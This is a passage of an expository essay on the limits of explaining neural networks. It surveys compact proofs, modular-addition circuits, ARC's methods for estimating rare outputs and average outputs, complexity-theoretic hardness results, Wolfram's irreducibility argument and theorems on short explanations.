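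The longer the list, the more computation the proof avoids. The researchers could feasibly run every input only for lists of up to four numbers. Lists of ten numbers would give about 10^18 inputs, but the computation needed for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the list's length, so ten numbers would take about six times as much as four. The researchers also tested their approach on 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths.

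These counts leave out the human work of finding the mechanism, though the researchers did this work only once and reused the strategies for every network. They could not find a much shorter way to check the copying step, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. The networks lacked the layers of ReLU units that most transformers have.

### Small errors and worst cases

A proof based on an explanation has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which changes a score by 0.01 up or down. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Without information about the directions, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. This allowance grows again if the result passes through another step with its own ignored effects.

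Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and the product is very close to a simple pattern. But when they simplified each table before multiplying, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the full tables, but that was the work they were trying to avoid.

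They call such errors "structureless" because no known pattern explains why the errors cancel, and they suspect that in many networks the cancellation has no short explanation that a person could understand. If so, proofs about networks with dozens of layers will either be long or guarantee very little, even when the explanation behind them is nearly right.

### Addition on a clock face

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues applied the same test to a transformer with a layer of 512 ReLU units. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer does such sums with trigonometry. Another team then found a variant, the "pizza" algorithm, which Yip and colleagues studied.

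An ordinary clock with twelve hours shows how it works. To add 5 hours to 10 o'clock:

1. Turn both numbers into points on the clock face. Measured clockwise from the top, 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees.
2. Take the point halfway between them. It lies inside the circle, in the direction of 225 degrees.
3. Double the angle. This gives 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.
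4. Score every possible answer by how closely its direction matches. The best match is 3.

The method fails for opposite numbers such as 10 and 4, because the point halfway between them is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. The trained network reduces this problem by using several circles. On a circle with frequency k, consecutive hours are k/59 of a full turn apart, so numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

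Using several circles also helps to separate the right answer from wrong ones. If we treat the circles as equally strong, the score of an answer c to the sum a + b is the total of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59) over the four frequencies k. The right answer scores 4. With only frequency 12, an answer that is off by five would score 0.994 out of 1, because five steps are 60/59 of a turn and end almost where they started. With all four frequencies, that answer scores only 0.85 out of 4.

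Researchers already knew from running the ReLU units on all 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs that the units double the angle, and Yip and colleagues worked out how. Each unit has a preferred direction φ. If the halfway point lies in direction s, the unit's output is proportional to ReLU(cos(s − φ)), which is largest when s equals φ and zero when they are more than 90 degrees apart. The unit then raises the scores of answers near the direction 2φ. Since the units that respond most have preferred directions close to s, the scores of answers near 2s rise the most.

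The total effect on an answer in direction θ is a sum over all the units, which approximates the area under a curve. Each unit contributes a rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at the unit's preferred direction. With infinitely many units, the sum would become an integral with an exact solution:

∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(2φ − θ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2s − θ),

where φ runs once around the circle. The result is largest when θ = 2s, so the layer favours the correct answer.

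This turns the question about the network into one about how well rectangles fill the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues split off a part of the formula that is easy to handle exactly. For the rest, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, whatever numbers the network is adding, so the curve differs from the top of a rectangle by at most twice the distance from the unit's preferred direction. The total error for all inputs can therefore be bounded using only the positions and widths of the rectangles. This proof takes a number of operations proportional to the number of weights, whereas running every input would take about 3,481 operations for each weight.

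The table gives the error as a share of the average size of the integral, so a guarantee of 1 or more would say nothing useful:

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The guaranteed error bound is more than ten times the actual error, and it covers only this layer, not how often the network adds correctly. The bound is loose partly because rectangles that are too dense in one place offset gaps next to them. Yip and colleagues have no quick way to calculate how much these errors cancel, which is again the problem of structureless errors.

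The explanation also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks on the task, and in 100 of them every unit used the same main frequency for its input and output. In those 100 networks, the actual error was below 0.1 for 82% of the circles, and the median guarantee for those circles was 0.40.

Looking inside the layer also explained why the network's scores hardly fell when two numbers were nearly opposite, although the algorithm predicts low scores in those cases. Yip and colleagues found that most units also respond weakly to a circle with twice their main frequency, which raises the score of the right answer just when the main circle fails.

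### Why rare events need so many samples

A good estimate can be useful even without a guarantee. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by sampling, or running it on random inputs and counting. This works well for common events but not for rare ones.

An event with probability p occurs about np times in n runs. With n = 1/p runs, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^(1/p), or about 37%. It takes about 3/p runs to reduce this to 5%. Estimating p accurately takes more runs than seeing the event once. The typical error, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(np), so an estimate to within 10% takes about 100/p runs, or 100 billion runs if p is one in a billion.

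Events this rare may matter because a widely used model processes far more inputs than its developers can test. What it receives can also change after testing, especially if someone is looking for inputs that cause trouble. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a long series of runs without the event doesn't reveal whether its probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

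Wu and Hilton work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the compact proofs by Gross and colleagues. Its researchers want to estimate such probabilities from a network's internal structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how many samples this could save. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. This takes about 3 million samples to arrive at the combined probability of 10^−18, whereas sampling for all three conditions at once would take about 10^18.

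The gain depends on knowing that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Sampling each condition separately would never reveal this mistake.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton compared four methods of estimating how often a language model ranks a particular token as most likely to come next. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of randomly generated input, such as strings of English words or fragments of code. For each model and kind of input, they first measured the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion runs. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

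Two of the methods use importance sampling, which means choosing inputs that make the event more likely and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a model produces a token only if two particular words appear in two particular places, each with a probability of one in 1,000, so that the event has a probability of one in a million. If the researchers raise the probability of each word to one half, the event occurs in a quarter of the runs. That is 250,000 times as often as it should, so they count each occurrence as 1/250,000 of an occurrence. On average this gives 1/4 × 1/250,000, or one in a million.

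It is hard to know which words to make more likely, so Wu and Hilton used gradients, which show roughly how much replacing a word would change the token's score. The version of their method that adjusts each position separately worked better on the smaller models, while the version that also accounts for how words interact worked better on the larger ones.

The other two methods do not search for inputs that trigger the event. The better one takes the values that ordinary runs produce just before the output and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial cases. Sorting makes it possible to count the cases that trigger the event without listing them all. The other, which is the simplest method, assumes that the gap between the token's score and the highest score of any token follows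 a bell curve.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the artificial combinations. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token, and ordinary sampling could do no better than that constant answer with so few runs. The scoring rule penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, the penalty is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so an estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets 1.4.

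*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate is zero. The method of artificial combinations treats uncorrelated parts as independent, though they may not be, and the resulting errors are mostly overestimates.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that don't search for inputs. Suppose a network computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a given result, but anyone who knows what the function does can treat its results as random and estimate the probability of each one as 2^−256. Wu and Hilton's experiments include no such case, and they cover only single tokens, whereas the failures people worry about may develop over thousands of tokens.

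### Average outputs calculated from the weights

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a network with random weights over random inputs, without running the network. The inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and every layer has n units.

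For example, suppose a single unit computes ReLU(0.6x + 0.8y), where x and y are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum 0.6x + 0.8y is also normal, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. ReLU sets negative values to 0, and calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989. An estimate from running the unit on 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

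In the next layer the calculation is no longer exact, because the outputs of ReLU units do not follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the values in each layer by numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants measure how much the values vary and how they vary together. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to some maximum order, and ends with the average output. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but, in wide enough networks, gives a smaller error.

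Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, sufficiently wide networks and small enough target errors, their best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of about n. The proof covers units that apply a polynomial instead of ReLU, but they tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer:

| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times less computation for the same squared error |
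| 4 | About 10 to 100 times less |
| 8 | Worse than sampling when the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order 4 |

The advantage is also large for rare events. In networks with four hidden layers, the researchers estimated the chance that a unit in the last of these layers would exceed a high threshold. They used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs is useless for probabilities much below one in 5,695. For probabilities about 100 times lower than that, their estimates were typically off by less than 30%. They still did better than the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

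These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, and attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

A larger limitation is that the method relies on random weights. In a wide random network, departures from a bell curve are small and the low orders capture most of them. Training can make particular high-order patterns important, and the algorithm would ignore them. ARC suggests telling the algorithm which patterns to follow and updating this information after each training step, but has not yet made this work. In 2025, it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. ARC says that even matching sampling on most of the larger networks in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models,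 would be "a major research breakthrough".

ARC nevertheless conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time. ARC calls this the "matching sampling principle". The algorithm has to reason from the network's structure. If it runs a network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it may not assume that other inputs also give 1 unless the explanation contains a reason. ARC has not defined this requirement exactly, so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle.

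A version of the conjecture that Wu and colleagues call bold implies that someone with a record of how two chess programs were made could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play. They also suggest testing it on other computations, such as the average behaviour of cellular automata. An estimate of that average could be accurate even if there were no shortcut for predicting any single cell.

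An explanation in ARC's sense may be as long and unreadable as the network, because only an algorithm needs to use it. Such an explanation would fail de Regt and Dieks's test of intelligibility. It would still explain more than a list of outputs, because it would describe the structure that makes some outputs common and others rare.

### How hard the general questions are

Gross, Yip and the ARC researchers all studied networks of a particular kind. Theorems about arbitrary networks are less encouraging. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network violate a given property is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every such network would therefore also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, for which researchers have sought one for decades without success.

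The reason is that a ReLU network can contain a logic puzzle. Take two statements, x and y, and two conditions: at least one statement is true, and at least one is false. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

[1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)] + [1 − ReLU(x + y − 1)] − m(x) − m(y),

where m(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1). Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and is smaller otherwise. For inputs between 0 and 1, m(x) is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so fractions reduce the output. The output therefore reaches 2 only if x and y solve the puzzle. The input (1, 0) gives 2, while (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) both give 1.

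The same construction works for puzzles with hundreds of statements and conditions. If we could always tell quickly whether the output of such a network ever reaches a certain value, we could solve all these puzzles quickly. If P ≠ NP, no method can do this quickly for every network.

Other questions about networks are at least as hard. Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared three kinds of model in 2020, all with inputs that are either 0 or 1. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, and a linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. "Fast" in this table means in polynomial time:

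| Question about one answer | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer? | NP-complete | Fast | Probably harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give the same answer? | Fast | As hard as counting a puzzle's solutions | As hard as counting a puzzle's solutions |

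ReLU networks are never easier to explain than decision trees or linear models, which fits the common view that they are harder to interpret. But whether a decision tree or linear model is easy to explain depends on what someone wants to know. For example, finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision tree's answer is NP-complete, even though people often recommend trees for their clarity.

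In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to find circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that performs a task by itself, such as the few units OpenAI's researchers found for closing a quotation. A network with 100 units has about 10^30 possible parts, and finding the smallest one that performs the task is intractable in general. Many versions of the problem remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough, or when quantities such as the number of layers are small.

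Removing units one at a time until nothing more can go may leave unnecessary units in the circuit. Two units may cancel each other out, so that removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both is harmless. Testing them one at a time would keep both. Adolfi and colleagues found that more modest goals are achievable. For example, a fast method can find a circuit for a single input that contains at least one unit it needs. Such a circuit may include many unnecessary units, but it gives researchers a place to start.

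### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Like the lower bounds for attention, these theorems rule out only methods that are fast for every network. The hard networks in the proofs have weights chosen to encode a puzzle rather than learned from data. Katz and colleagues themselves checked safety properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each unit can be on or off, which gives up to 2^300 combinations, but their program could rule out large numbers of them at once.

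There is also no theorem that training avoids networks that are hard to analyse. People can train a network to imitate a computation that is hard to analyse, and a network trained on ordinary data might contain one too. Success in explaining networks that find the largest number or do modular addition is weak evidence about trained networks in general, because researchers chose those tasks for their simple structure.

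A single input is enough to show that a network violates a property, but if no input violates it, there may also be no comparably short proof of that. Most computer scientists believe that some logic puzzles without a solution have no short proof that a solution doesn't exist. If so, the corresponding networks have properties that hold for every input but that no short argument can establish.

An estimate can avoid this difficulty because it need not settle what happens on every input. Suppose a puzzle with 100 statements has either one solution or none. The corresponding network then reaches its highest output on either one or none of the 2^100 combinations of zeros and ones. Estimating the fraction of combinations that do this as 0 is off by at most 2^−100. But a method that could reliably distinguish 2^−100 from 0 would solve the puzzle, so no fast method can estimate such small probabilities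 accurately for every network unless P = NP. ARC's principle does not require that accuracy, only errors as small as those of sampling, which would also miss the solution.

The theorems also assume that researchers start with the finished weights. ARC hopes to construct the explanation during training, recording structure as it forms, and conjectures that this need not take much more computation than the training itself. Developers can keep a complete record of training, so the hardness of analysing finished weights does not rule out this approach. Nobody has yet constructed an explanation this way for a network in which training changes every layer.

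## The argument that some network behaviour has no explanation

In a paper published in 1951, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested, without proving it, that the simplest description of what a visual system does may be a diagram of its own wiring. Anyone can define a triangle in a sentence, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides or missing corners, and they notice when a cloud looks like a face. A full description of what counts as a likeness could be longer than a diagram of the connections that detect it.

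Von Neumann's suggestion is about description length. In his 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram reached a similar conclusion by thinking about running time.

### Programs that happen to work

Wolfram's argument has three premises:

1. Training selects for performance, whether or not anyone can understand the result.
2. Most programs that perform well are computationally irreducible.
3. An irreducible process has no general narrative explanation.

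If all three are true, a typical trained network has no such explanation.

Wolfram's evidence comes from systems simpler than neural networks that can still learn. One is a cellular automaton with three colours, whose rule has 27 entries. He wanted a pattern that would last exactly 40 steps before every cell turned white. He changed one random entry at a time and discarded any change that took the lifetime further from 40. This worked, and different random changes led to rules that seemed to reach the goal in different ways.

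He then built "rule arrays", which are more like neural networks because different positions can follow different rules. The cell at each position uses either Rule 4 or Rule 146 at each step, and this choice acts as a weight. He switched the rule at random places in the array until the pattern grown from one black cell lasted exactly 50 steps. A few of the resulting arrays were simple, but most looked as if they just happened to work.

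Wolfram also trained a rule array to compute a function that jumps between 0 and 1, representing each input by the position of a single black cell. After 50,000 random changes, the array came close to the right answers. When he repeated the training, it almost always succeeded, but he could not recognise a mechanism in any of the results.

He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. A builder who makes bricks can explain their shape, but the only explanation for a stone wall's particular pattern is that these stones were available and fitted together.

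Wolfram concludes that people have to choose between power and predictability. To guarantee in advance what a system will do, they have to build it so that its behaviour has shortcuts, but then it can't make full use of computation. He admits that networks might not need this full power, because their tasks might have solutions with shortcuts. But even on very simple tasks, his random changes led to processes that he expects to be irreducible. He therefore doubts that machine learning would be as successful if its results had to be understandable.

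He allows, however, that every irreducible process has pockets of reducibility, so a science of machine learning is possible if some of these pockets concern things people can measure and care about.

### A solution that anyone can understand

Wolfram notes that the 50-step problem also has a simple solution, which uses a single copy of Rule 146. Under Rule 4, a black cell stays black if both its neighbours are white, and every other cell becomes or stays white. A lone black cell therefore persists. Rule 146 turns a lone black cell white, so if the black cell's position at the 50th step uses Rule 146 and every other position uses Rule 4, the pattern ends at exactly that step. This explains the array completely and also answers what-if questions. If the copy of Rule 146 were at the 30th step, the pattern would end there.

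Random changes will rarely lead to this solution. At each step, only the choices of rule for the black cell and its two neighbours matter, because both rules keep a white cell white if its neighbours are white. The solution therefore fixes 3 × 50 = 150 choices and leaves the others open. The chance that a randomly filled array would get all 150 right is one in 2^150, or about one in 10^45. Changing one choice at a time is more efficient than filling whole arrays at random, but nothing in the procedure favours this solution over others that also last 50 steps.

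Wolfram got a different result when he tried every possible single change at each step and made whichever one helped most. Starting from a uniform array, this procedure led to a solution that he describes as "mechanical". On the task of learning a function, it almost always got stuck. Neural network training also follows the direction in which the error falls fastest, though it adjusts continuous weights and usually starts from random ones. So the mutation experiments show that selecting for performance can produce arrays that nobody understands, but not that every method of selection will.

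### What training selects for

The first premise is literally true. Developers usually train a network to reduce its errors, and the measure of error does not include whether people can understand the network. But training could still favour simple solutions as a side effect.

The best-known sign of this is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, this change typically comes with a fall in the network's internal complexity, measured for example by its description length. The network appears to replace a large collection of memorised answers with something more compact.

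A more compact solution need not be easier to understand. Wolfram searched for the smallest arrays that compute a single step of Rule 30, using only XOR and AND, which gives black if both inputs are black. He found two arrays of the minimum size and could not see in either of them how the computation works. He also built an array directly from the formula

left XOR centre XOR right XOR (centre AND right).

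This array is much larger, but anyone who has the formula can follow it. Grokking is therefore evidence that training sometimes favours short descriptions, though these are not necessarily readable.

Developers can also change what training selects for. They can force most weights to be 0, as OpenAI did with the models that learned to close a quotation. The first premise describes how people usually train networks, so it doesn't rule out understandable networks.

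### Whether the successful programs are irreducible

Wolfram doesn't prove that his rule arrays are irreducible. He says only that the processes in them are "what we can expect to be" irreducible, and his evidence is mainly that they look complicated and that he could not find a mechanism. Complicated appearances have been misleading before, as with the powers of 3 in base 6 and the pattern of Rule 22.

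Irreducibility also has no clear meaning for a single finished array. Zwirn's definition compares the work of predicting the nth state with the work of running the process as n grows. An array whose pattern ends after 50 steps has no 1,000th state, and a program that prints "50" gives its lifetime immediately. A table with one entry for each position of the black cell can replace running the array that computes a function. Wolfram could claim instead that no program can find the lifetimes of rule arrays of every size much faster than by running them. That may well be true, but many individual arrays could still have shortcuts, as the one with a single copy of Rule 146 does.

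The second premise is about most successful programs, so a few understandable networks don't refute it. But researchers have found recognisable mechanisms in trained networks, such as attention scores that pick out the largest number and the trigonometry one network uses for modular addition. Nobody designed these mechanisms, so training doesn't always end in a process that just happens to work. The researchers chose tasks with simple structure, so their findings don't show how common such mechanisms are.

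Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* gives some evidence about which tasks networks can learn. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters to predict a cellular automaton. It received 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, and had to continue the pattern from the top half of the picture. It was usually right where the pattern was simple, but often only roughly right where it was complicated. In the later essay, Wolfram adds that machine learning can't usually carry out a particular irreducible computation correctly, although it does well on many "human-like tasks".

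This suggests that the tasks networks do well have regularities they can use, but it doesn't show that networks use them in an orderly way. For example, lasting exactly 50 steps is a simple goal, but most of Wolfram's arrays seem to reach it in a complicated way.

### Short reasons for long processes

The third premise is that behaviour with no shortcut has no explanation, but this does not always follow. Suppose a program shuffles five cards using digits from the centre column of Rule 30, checks whether they are in order, and shuffles again if they are not. There are 120 possible orders, so it would typically need about 120 shuffles. Nobody knows a way to predict the exact number without computing the digits. But we can easily explain why the cards are in order when the program stops, since it stops only if they are.

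The same is true of the comparison with a wall. There may be no theory of why a particular stone lies next to another, but a builder can explain why the wall stands. Each stone rests on those below it, and weight and friction hold it in place. This explanation works for many patterns of stones.

Wolfram's rule arrays resemble the card program. An array lasts exactly 50 steps because he kept changing it until it did. This reason is short and true, but it doesn't explain how any particular array lasts exactly 50 steps.

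One of his own tools partly answers that. He makes a "change map" by flipping each choice of rule in turn and recording how the lifetime changes. The map shows which parts of the array affect the lifetime. An array with 50 rows and 50 columns requires 2,500 runs of up to 2,500 cell updates each, or up to about 6 million updates in total. Strevens would count this as progress, because it separates the factors that made a difference from those that didn't. But the map tests only one change at a time, and Jonas and Kording's experiments on the microchip showed how misleading the results of such tests can be.

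For a neural network, a reason like the card program's explains only its answers to the training examples. Training would have changed the weights if those answers had been bad, but it didn't check the network's answers to new inputs. If the network is usually right on new inputs too, that success needs a separate explanation.

Wolfram had trained the array to compute a function using only starting rows with exactly one black cell. He then ran it on every possible starting row. The most common result was an entirely white row. The next most common were the two rows that represent the function's values, 0 and 1, so the array had a clear tendency towards meaningful outputs. But he found no simple way to describe which starting rows led to which result, and changing a single cell could switch the result.

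There may therefore be a short reason for a broad success but not for each boundary between one answer and another. This conclusion is narrower than Wolfram's and compatible with his exception for pockets of reducibility. He could reply that the card program has a simple explanation only because a person added the check, and that random changes would rarely produce anything as clear. That would be another claim about how common understandable programs are, which his experiments with rule arrays can't settle for neural networks.

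### Knowledge that resists compression

Lillicrap and Kording's reason for doubt does not depend on irreducible processes. They argue that a network has to contain a lot of information to do well in a complicated world, and that much of this information follows no rule. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a shorter description would have to leave some of them out. Adults know such facts about roughly 30,000 categories of object, and they have learned more than a megabyte of information about their language.

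They also point to attempts to make networks smaller. In 2019, researchers could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the reduced networks were not understandable. Go presents a similar difficulty. People have long tried to condense good play into books of advice, but any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter a great deal.

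Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare the brain to a gas, whose behaviour can be summarised by a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain, but gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose the effects of past events, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects from long ago. A lossy summary could still help to predict something specific, such as eye movements, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short model could do everything the brain does.

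They therefore recommend explaining a network by its architecture, its learning rule and the goal of its training, all of which can be written in a few equations. Everything else in the network comes from the training data.

But the data can be as hard to survey as the weights. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, estimates that the language model GPT-3 learned from about 245 billion words. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read them all. He adds that users of a model often have no access to its training data. He compares explaining a model without that data to explaining the course of a river by the motion of the water, without mentioning the valley.

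The argument about balloons shows that a complete description has to be long, but an explanation of how a network uses its knowledge might still be short. A telephone directory with a million entries can't be reduced to a page, but one sentence can explain how to find a number in it, because the names are in alphabetical order. If a network stores facts about balloons the same way it stores facts about bridges, researchers could explain the method once without listing the facts. Whether trained networks are organised like this is an empirical question. Skill at Go may be harder to explain briefly, because the many rules for playing well are part of the skill itself.

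Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether networks trained on complex tasks can be understood. They say researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing how trained networks work, good enough to build a powerful network without training it. They also say such understanding may be impossible, and that researchers could start looking for a proof.

Sarkar argues that explanations must leave out more as models grow, because people can take in only so much information. He doubts that there will be a satisfactory explanation for every prediction of a model as complex as a brain. But in one of his everyday examples, a child who has eaten some of his brother's dessert explains that his brother stole a sausage from him first. This leaves out nearly everything that happened in the child's brain, but it answers his mother's question about why he didn't leave his brother's share alone.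 A question about a network can be equally narrow, and then a very short answer may be enough.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the whole research programme in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*, an essay from May 2025. They would rather study AI systems from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns, as scientists do with other complex systems. Some researchers still look for mechanisms. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), for example, cites the essay but is about extracting circuits. If the essay's advice is right, the best explanations of networks may be statements about broad features, like the laws that Bedau found in simulations of simple creatures. That would be a reason to look for explanations at a different level, but it wouldn't show that there are none.

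### What theorems about short explanations prove

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates a model. It measures both by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Its "complexity gap theorem" states that an explanation substantially simpler than the model gives a different answer from the model on at least one input.

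The proof is short. If the explanation agreed with the model on every input, the explanation's program would also compute the model. The model would then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption that it is more complex. The theorem is therefore almost a restatement of the definition.

It implies much less than its name suggests:

- A single wrong answer is enough to satisfy the theorem, and it could be on an input that never occurs. The description "it returns the larger number" is wrong about the network b + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a − 63) when a is above 63, but it is perfect for someone who only uses numbers up to 63.
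- A model with many weights can have a low Kolmogorov complexity. The training code, the data and the random starting values determine the final weights, provided the arithmetic is also the same. If a few lines of code generate the data, as they can for modular addition, a few pages of code are enough to reproduce the whole network.
- The theorem concerns the length of programs and leaves out how long they run. The program for Rule 30 is tiny, so the theorem has no bearing on whether there is a shortcut for its centre column.
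- An imitation may explain nothing. Retraining the modular-addition network gives an exact copy from a short program, but running that program does not reveal the trigonometry.

Rao also concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The gap theorem alone doesn't support this if "negligible" refers to the average error. An explanation that fails on one prompt in a trillion has a negligible average error, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

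In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that no explanation of a model that performs well in a complex environment can be both completely faithful and understandable to people. An explanation is completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. They do not define what makes an explanation understandable, and assume only that it has to be short.

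The proof works by compressing the correct outputs. Someone who knows the probability of each output can give likely outputs short codes. For example, an output with a probability of 1/1,024 needs about 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. The output can be reconstructed from the input, the explanation and the code, so the combined length of the explanation and the code can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces the output from the input, apart from small corrections.

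Suppose the shortest program that turns a question into a correct answer is 3,000 bits long, and the model gives that answer a probability of 2^−1,000. Encoding the answer with the model's probabilities then takes 1,000 bits, so the explanation needs about 2,000. At seven bits per character, that is about 290 characters, or a few sentences.

This limit is weak for a single question. A program can always print the answer, so the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. But if 1,000 questions like this one have answers with nothing in common, the same reasoning requires a single explanation covering all of them to be about 2 million bits long, or 290,000 characters. As in Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons, the explanation is long because it has to contain many unrelated facts.

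Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. They state that their theorem does not limit partial explanations or consider running time. Nobody can calculate in practice how complex a real environment is, as they define complexity, so the theorem does not give a minimum length for an explanation of any actual language model. Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection about prediction applies here too, because people rarely demand perfection from explanations in other sciences.

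### Explanatory optimism

One reason to expect explanations is that networks, such as the small transformers Liu and colleagues trained, succeed on new inputs. Memorised answers cannot account for this, so something about these networks must match the task.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a network that generalises contains structure for researchers to find. They reason that the world contains regularities, such as the motion of a pendulum, which a formula can describe in place of a long table of measurements. Training data inherit some of these regularities, and a network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has learned them.

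They also set a strict standard for an explanation, which must match the network's intermediate values at each layer as well as its outputs. By this standard, a correct explanation of one of the two networks that return the larger of two numbers is wrong about the other.

People may not be able to understand a network's behaviour even if it has structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a compressed computer file contains the same information as the original in fewer bits but is not easier to understand. They therefore propose a further conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important about how an intelligence with implicit knowledge behaves, as long as it belongs to a suitable class. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. The main obstacle would be "alien concepts", which a network relies on but nobody can translate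 into human terms.

The conjecture is that some minds may be able to understand any mind of a comparable kind. It allows people plenty of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. It is inspired by the physicist David Deutsch and by universal computers, each of which can simulate any other.

Wolfram also starts from universality but draws a nearly opposite conclusion. He argues that because people and networks are equally capable of computation, people generally can't predict what a network will do faster than the network does it. The two views are compatible, because someone who can't predict a behaviour in advance may still understand it afterwards. But universality doesn't establish optimism either. It implies that a person with enough paper and time could carry out every operation in a network, but doing so would only simulate the network, not explain it.

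Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments for their conjecture, and they leave its central terms for others to define. They think the success of mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture, and they say that a convincing argument against even its weak form should lead researchers to reconsider their direction. How much counts as "most" depends on the purpose, since someone who wants to steer a model roughly may need much less than someone who wants a guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that nobody can interpret a network as such, only "at a given scale of precision".

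More practical support comes from networks trained to be easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, work with transformers in which most weights are 0. OpenAI's account of how a model closes a quotation uses this approach. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes a similar claim for single weights. These results count against the view that selecting for performance always produces an unreadable process, because the sparse models still learned their tasks.

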